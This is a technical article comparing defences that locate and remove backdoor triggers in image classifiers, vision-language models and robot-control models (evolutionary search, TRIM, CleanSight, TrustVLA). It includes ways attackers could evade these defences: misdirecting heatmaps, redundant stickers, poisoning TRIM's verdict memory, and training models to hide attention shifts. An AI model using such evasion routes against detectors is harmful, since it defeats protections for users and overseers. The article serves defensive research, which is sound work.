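A defender can test the heatmap instead of trying to stabilise it, by changing the highlighted region of the image and running the model again. This exposes many cases where the heatmap highlights the wrong region, but it doesn't reveal where the trigger is. If an attacker has misdirected the heatmap, the defence still misses the trigger unless it searches the rest of the image or has another reason to reject the input.

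### What removal and pasting can prove

Suppose a sticker on a stop sign makes a model classify it as a speed limit sign, and an attacker has made the heatmap highlight a patch of sky instead of the sticker. The defender repaints the sky, and the classification doesn't change. This shows the defender that the sky didn't cause the error, but the trigger could still be anywhere else in the picture.

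A defender who rejected every image that behaves this way would reject many clean ones. If someone hides one wheel in a clean photograph of a truck, for example, the model may still classify it as a truck because the cab is visible. But accepting all such images would mean accepting the doctored stop sign too.

Removing the highlighted region tests whether the model's prediction depends on it, but a changed prediction is ambiguous, since removing the word "stop" from a clean sign may change the prediction as much as removing a trigger sticker. Pasting the region onto clean images, as SentiNet does, helps to separate these cases by testing whether the region can produce the same prediction there.

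| Region | Does removing it change the answer? | Does pasting it change clean images? |
|---|---|---|
| The only sticker on a sign | Yes | Yes |
| One of two identical stickers | No | Yes |
| The word "stop" on a clean sign | Often | Seldom |
| A patch of sky | No | No |

If an image contains two identical stickers, removing either one leaves the other to activate the backdoor. A defence that removes one region at a time can therefore test both stickers and judge both harmless.

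### The cost of searching the whole image

A defender can search for a trigger without a heatmap by covering each part of the image in turn. For a 224 by 224 image, a window 32 pixels wide that moves in steps of 16 has (224 − 32)/16 + 1 = 13 positions in each direction. The search takes 13 × 13 = 169 forward passes, plus one for the uncovered image. A gradient heatmap takes one forward and one backward pass.

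Neighbouring windows overlap by half, so any trigger up to 16 pixels wide fits entirely inside at least one window. The search computes no gradients, so manipulating gradients doesn't help an attacker.

A trigger 32 pixels wide fits inside a 32-pixel window only if it lines up with the grid. If it is off by 8 pixels in both directions, the best window covers 24 by 24 of its pixels, or 56%, and the rest may still activate the backdoor. A 48-pixel window moved in steps of 16 would cover any such trigger and needs only 144 passes. But it hides 4.6% of the image instead of 2.0%, so it is more likely to hide something the model needs on a clean image.

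Searching for two redundant stickers takes much more computation, because the 169 windows form 14,196 pairs and the defender would have to cover both windows of each pair at once.

### An evolutionary search that starts from Grad-CAM

Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *Evolutionary Trigger Detection and Lightweight Model Repair Based Backdoor Defense*, use a gradient heatmap only to choose where the search begins. Their method works as follows:

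1. Compute a Grad-CAM map, keep the part above 0.7, and draw a slightly enlarged rectangle around it.
2. Start with 40 random candidate rectangles, each described by its corner, height and width.
3. Create a new version of each candidate by mixing in differences between other candidates. Keep whichever version scores higher.
4. Repeat for up to 100 generations, or until ten generations pass without improvement.
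5. Paste the best region onto clean images. If most of them change to the suspect image's class, treat the input as poisoned.

The score combines removal and pasting:

$$\text{score} = 1000\,r + 1000\,p - \frac{s^2}{S}$$

Here $r$ is 1 if filling the rectangle with the image's average colour changes the prediction, and 0 otherwise. The number $p$ is the share of ten clean images whose prediction changes to the suspect image's class after pasting. The last term penalises larger rectangles, where $s$ is the area of the rectangle and $S$ is the area of the image.

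On a 160 by 160 image, a 40 by 40 rectangle that passes both tests completely scores 1,900. An 80 by 80 rectangle with the same effects scores 400, so the search favours rectangles that fit tightly around the trigger.

Zhou and colleagues compared their search with Februus on three backdoored networks. The table gives the share of attacks that still succeeded.

| Network and task | No defence | Februus | Evolutionary search |
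|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20, traffic signs | 99.18% | 0.49% | 0% |
| VGG-16, faces | 100% | 92.83% | 0% |
| MobileNet, faces | 99.39% | 3.48% | 0.72% |

They blame Grad-CAM for Februus's failure on VGG-16. The trigger was fairly large, and when the map marked only part of it, the rest still activated the backdoor. But the comparison may be unfair to Februus. Its accuracy on clean German traffic signs fell to 77.02% in this trial, while the evolutionary search kept the original 99.97%. Februus's developers had reported 95.13% with a different network, so better settings might have helped.

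The search also stopped every attack when the researchers pasted two or three triggers onto each face, while Februus let through 28.5% of attacks with two triggers and 50.9% with three. The pasting term helps here because it can give a rectangle around one trigger up to 1,000 points even if another trigger keeps the prediction unchanged.

In the evolutionary search, scoring one rectangle takes 11 runs of the network, one for removal and ten for pasting, so a generation of 40 rectangles takes 440 runs. The example that Zhou and colleagues plot finished after 11 generations, or about 5,000 runs, and a full search would take about 44,000. The 169-window grid would need 1,859 runs even with ten pastings per window. The evolutionary search therefore takes more computation than the grid, but it can adjust the size and shape of the rectangle.

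Using 10 candidate rectangles instead of 40 raised the attack success rate on traffic signs from 0% to 15.49%. The trigger on these signs was only 2 by 2 pixels.

A heatmap that covers half the trigger is a good starting point for this search, but one that highlights the opposite corner could defeat it. The method looks for the trigger mainly inside the Grad-CAM rectangle, and if it finds no influential region there, it treats the image as clean. Zhou and colleagues say their method could work without Grad-CAM, but they don't report testing it that way or against an attacker who knows about the defence.

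When the search succeeds, the defender also gets a usable copy of the trigger. The researchers pasted this copy onto two images per class, kept the correct labels, and retrained the network briefly. Together, the search and retraining reduced attack success to 0% on all three networks.

### Repainting regions using only the model's outputs

TRIM, the system in *Beyond Small Patches*, chooses its regions with a separate segmentation program, so they tend to follow the outlines of objects. TRIM ignores regions larger than a quarter of the image, since they probably show the main object or the background. It repaints each remaining region separately and runs the model again. Finally, it goes back to the original image and repaints all the regions that changed the prediction when repainted individually.

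Segmentation divided an ImageNet picture into about 50 regions, compared with 169 windows in the grid. It can also adapt to the size of a sticker, but only if the program separates the sticker from its surroundings.

In the main tests, which used 3-by-3-pixel triggers, average attack success fell from 97.94% to 3.77% on CIFAR-10 and from 78.45% to 5.06% on a ten-class subset of ImageNet. Accuracy on clean images fell by about six percentage points on CIFAR-10 and five on the ImageNet subset. In a further CIFAR-10 test with 7-by-7-pixel triggers, average attack success fell to 1.07%.

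The larger triggers covered less than 5% of a CIFAR-10 image, so these results don't show how TRIM would handle a sticker covering a quarter of the image, which its size limit would exclude. Repainting more regions made the defence worse in one sensitivity test. Increasing the proportion of regions selected for repainting from 0.15 to 0.50 reduced clean accuracy from 78.5% to 38.2% and raised the attack's success rate from 3.6% to 12.1%.

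The paper acknowledges that one trigger can hide another when TRIM removes regions one at a time. In its test with two separate triggers, the attack success rate still fell from 91.56% to 3.45%. Those triggers may not have been fully redundant, and TRIM may have recognised some of them from earlier images.

TRIM stores the regions it has tested. If a new region is similar enough to a stored one, it reuses the earlier verdict. This saves time because repainting with a generative model took about seven seconds per picture. After 1,000 ImageNet pictures, only 28% of the regions still needed repainting.

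An informed attacker might be able to exploit this memory by first submitting an image with two identical stickers. Removing either one would change nothing, so TRIM would store the sticker as harmless, and a later image with a single sticker could then escape testing. The published rule leaves this possible, but the main experiments use existing attacks, none of them designed to evade TRIM. The most difficult of those attacks generated a different trigger for every image and still succeeded 16.34% of the time.

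### Attention in place of gradients

A defender can also use a transformer's attention weights, read during an ordinary forward pass, to choose which parts of an input to test. The weights apply to tokens, the pieces into which the model divides an image or text.

An attention weight doesn't measure the same thing as a gradient, and it doesn't fully determine how much a token contributes to the next layer. Suppose a model gives two tokens weights of 0.9 and 0.1, and their values are 0.1 and 5. They contribute 0.09 and 0.5, so the second token contributes more than five times as much despite getting far less attention.

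Experiments that move gradient heatmaps don't show that attention is equally easy to move, and a successful attention defence doesn't show that Grad-CAM would have worked. Mehrpanah and colleagues found that a training change that steadied gradient maps could make attention maps easier to manipulate.

Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Attention Purification for Backdoored Large Vision Language Models*, use attention to protect models that caption images and answer questions about them. They found that a trigger made the model give more attention to the image and less to the user's text, which they call attention stealing. Their defence, CleanSight, measures this with a ratio:

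$$\frac{\text{attention on image tokens}}{\text{attention on the user's text}}$$

If the image receives 0.3 of the attention and the text 0.5, the ratio of image to text attention is 0.6. A trigger that changes these shares to 0.6 and 0.2 raises the ratio to 3. The attention heads in a layer each compute their own weights, so CleanSight calculates a ratio for every head in a few middle layers. It compares these ratios with those from 200 clean examples and flags an input that is further from the clean average than about 99% of the examples are.

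For a flagged input, CleanSight finds every image token that receives more than 0.0001 of any head's attention and blocks these tokens in the later layers. It relies on attention much as Februus relies on Grad-CAM. Unlike the two searches above, it doesn't check whether blocking a particular token changes the answer.

Zhang and colleagues tested CleanSight against six attacks on four datasets. Without a defence, the attacks succeeded at least 92% of the time. With CleanSight, no attack succeeded more than 4.74% of the time, even those that warped the whole image or blended a picture into it. The quality of answers to clean inputs usually changed little, but in the worst captioning case the score fell from 104 to 86.

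Choosing the right tokens to remove was essential. When the researchers removed 90% of the image tokens at random instead, the three attacks they tried still succeeded at least 98.8% of the time.

### Informed attacks on CleanSight

Zhang and colleagues also tested training-time attackers who knew how CleanSight worked. One trained the model to keep the attention ratio low, and another trained it to keep CleanSight's whole detection score in the normal range. A third spread attention evenly over the image so that no token would stand out. CleanSight reduced the attack success rate to 0% for patch and blended triggers in all three cases. The highest rate with CleanSight in place was 7.4%, for a faint trigger that varied from image to image.

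The tests don't establish the researchers' conclusion that an attacker can't fully hide the shift in attention without destroying the backdoor. CleanSight still detected 92% to 100% of the poisoned inputs, so the training penalties largely failed to make them look normal. In eight of the nine tests, the backdoor still worked at least 88% of the time without the defence. A stronger penalty might have hidden the shift better, but the researchers don't report how the results vary with the penalty's strength.

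The low pruning threshold may explain why spreading attention evenly didn't help. LLaVA-1.5, the model in this test, divides an image into 576 tokens. If a head gives the image just 6% of its attention and spreads it evenly, each token receives slightly more than 0.0001. CleanSight would then block every image token, including those that carry the trigger.

None of these attackers added a small perturbation to the image at test time to move the heatmap's highlighted region. The results therefore provide little evidence about the kind of attack that most research on fragile heatmaps has studied.

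### Testing the regions that attention suggests

*TrustVLA* (Fu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) combines attention with a removal test to protect models that use camera images and written instructions to control robots. A trigger in view of the camera can make the robot fail its task.

TrustVLA first computes a risk score, $R$, from the model's internal activity. At each layer, it estimates how uncertain the model is at each image token. In the backdoored models, a trigger made this uncertainty unusually even across the image in late layers and unusually uneven in the first layer. TrustVLA combines such signs into $R$ and raises an alarm when $R$ passes a threshold set from clean runs.

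After an alarm, TrustVLA looks for tokens that receive relatively more attention in the late layers than in the network as a whole. It groups them into compact regions of at most 16 tokens, about 6% of the image grid. Then it masks each region and measures the drop in the risk score:

$$\Delta = R(\text{image}) - R(\text{image with the region masked})$$

Suppose the threshold is 3 and an image scores 9. TrustVLA rejects a bowl as the cause if masking it lowers the score only to 8.5, but passes a purple block if masking it lowers the score to 1.2. It then chooses among the passing regions by weighing the drop in score against the region's area, and repaints the chosen region.

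If no region passes, TrustVLA reports a failure. Misdirected attention alone should therefore cause a halt, as long as the risk score still triggers the alarm. This is an advantage over the evolutionary search, in which a failed search counts as evidence that the image is clean.

In simulation, two existing backdoor attacks reduced the robot's success rate from over 92% to zero on four sets of tasks. With TrustVLA, the robot completed 84.0% to 97.6% of the tasks despite the trigger. TrustVLA detected 3,989 of 4,000 triggered runs and raised no false alarms in 4,000 clean ones.

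Fu and colleagues separately compared ways of choosing the region to repaint. The table shows how often the robot succeeded with the trigger present, over 200 runs for each set of tasks.

| How TrustVLA chose the region | Spatial | Object | Goal | LIBERO-10 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention alone | 81.0% | 86.0% | 66.5% | 62.5% | 74.0% |
| Largest drop in risk score | 98.0% | 91.0% | 87.0% | 48.0% | 81.0% |
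| Full method | 98.0% | 98.0% | 74.0% | 83.5% | 88.4% |

Attention alone gave uneven results, and testing the regions helped on average. But choosing the region that produced the largest drop did worse than attention alone on LIBERO-10, which has the most cluttered scenes. The full method also merges neighbouring regions that produce similar drops. This helped greatly on LIBERO-10 but reduced success on the Goal tasks, where the merged region was sometimes too large.

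A drop in the risk score can therefore identify the right place without showing how much to repaint. When the researchers supplied the trigger's true location, the robot succeeded in 96.1% of the main simulated runs for one attack, compared with 90.2% when TrustVLA had to find it. Most of the remaining failures came from errors in locating the trigger or judging its extent.

TrustVLA also worked with a physical trigger, though less reliably. A purple wooden block reduced a robot arm's successes from 17 to 1 in 30 attempts at moving strawberries, and from 28 to 1 in 30 attempts at stacking blocks. TrustVLA restored 15 successes in the first task and 24 in the second. In the simulated tests, the defence took at most 50 milliseconds per action on average, compared with roughly 110 for the control model.

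To simulate an informed attacker, Fu and colleagues retrained a backdoored model so that its internal activity was similar with and without the trigger. They tried two penalty strengths on one set of tasks, with 50 triggered runs at each strength. TrustVLA detected all 50 runs at both strengths, though that result is still compatible with a true miss rate of about 6%.

This attacker tried to evade the risk score but did not also try to hide the trigger from the search. Fu and colleagues say their claim does not cover attackers who imitate normal internal activity while suppressing localisation. An attacker who controls the training and knows how TrustVLA works would have reason to try both at once.
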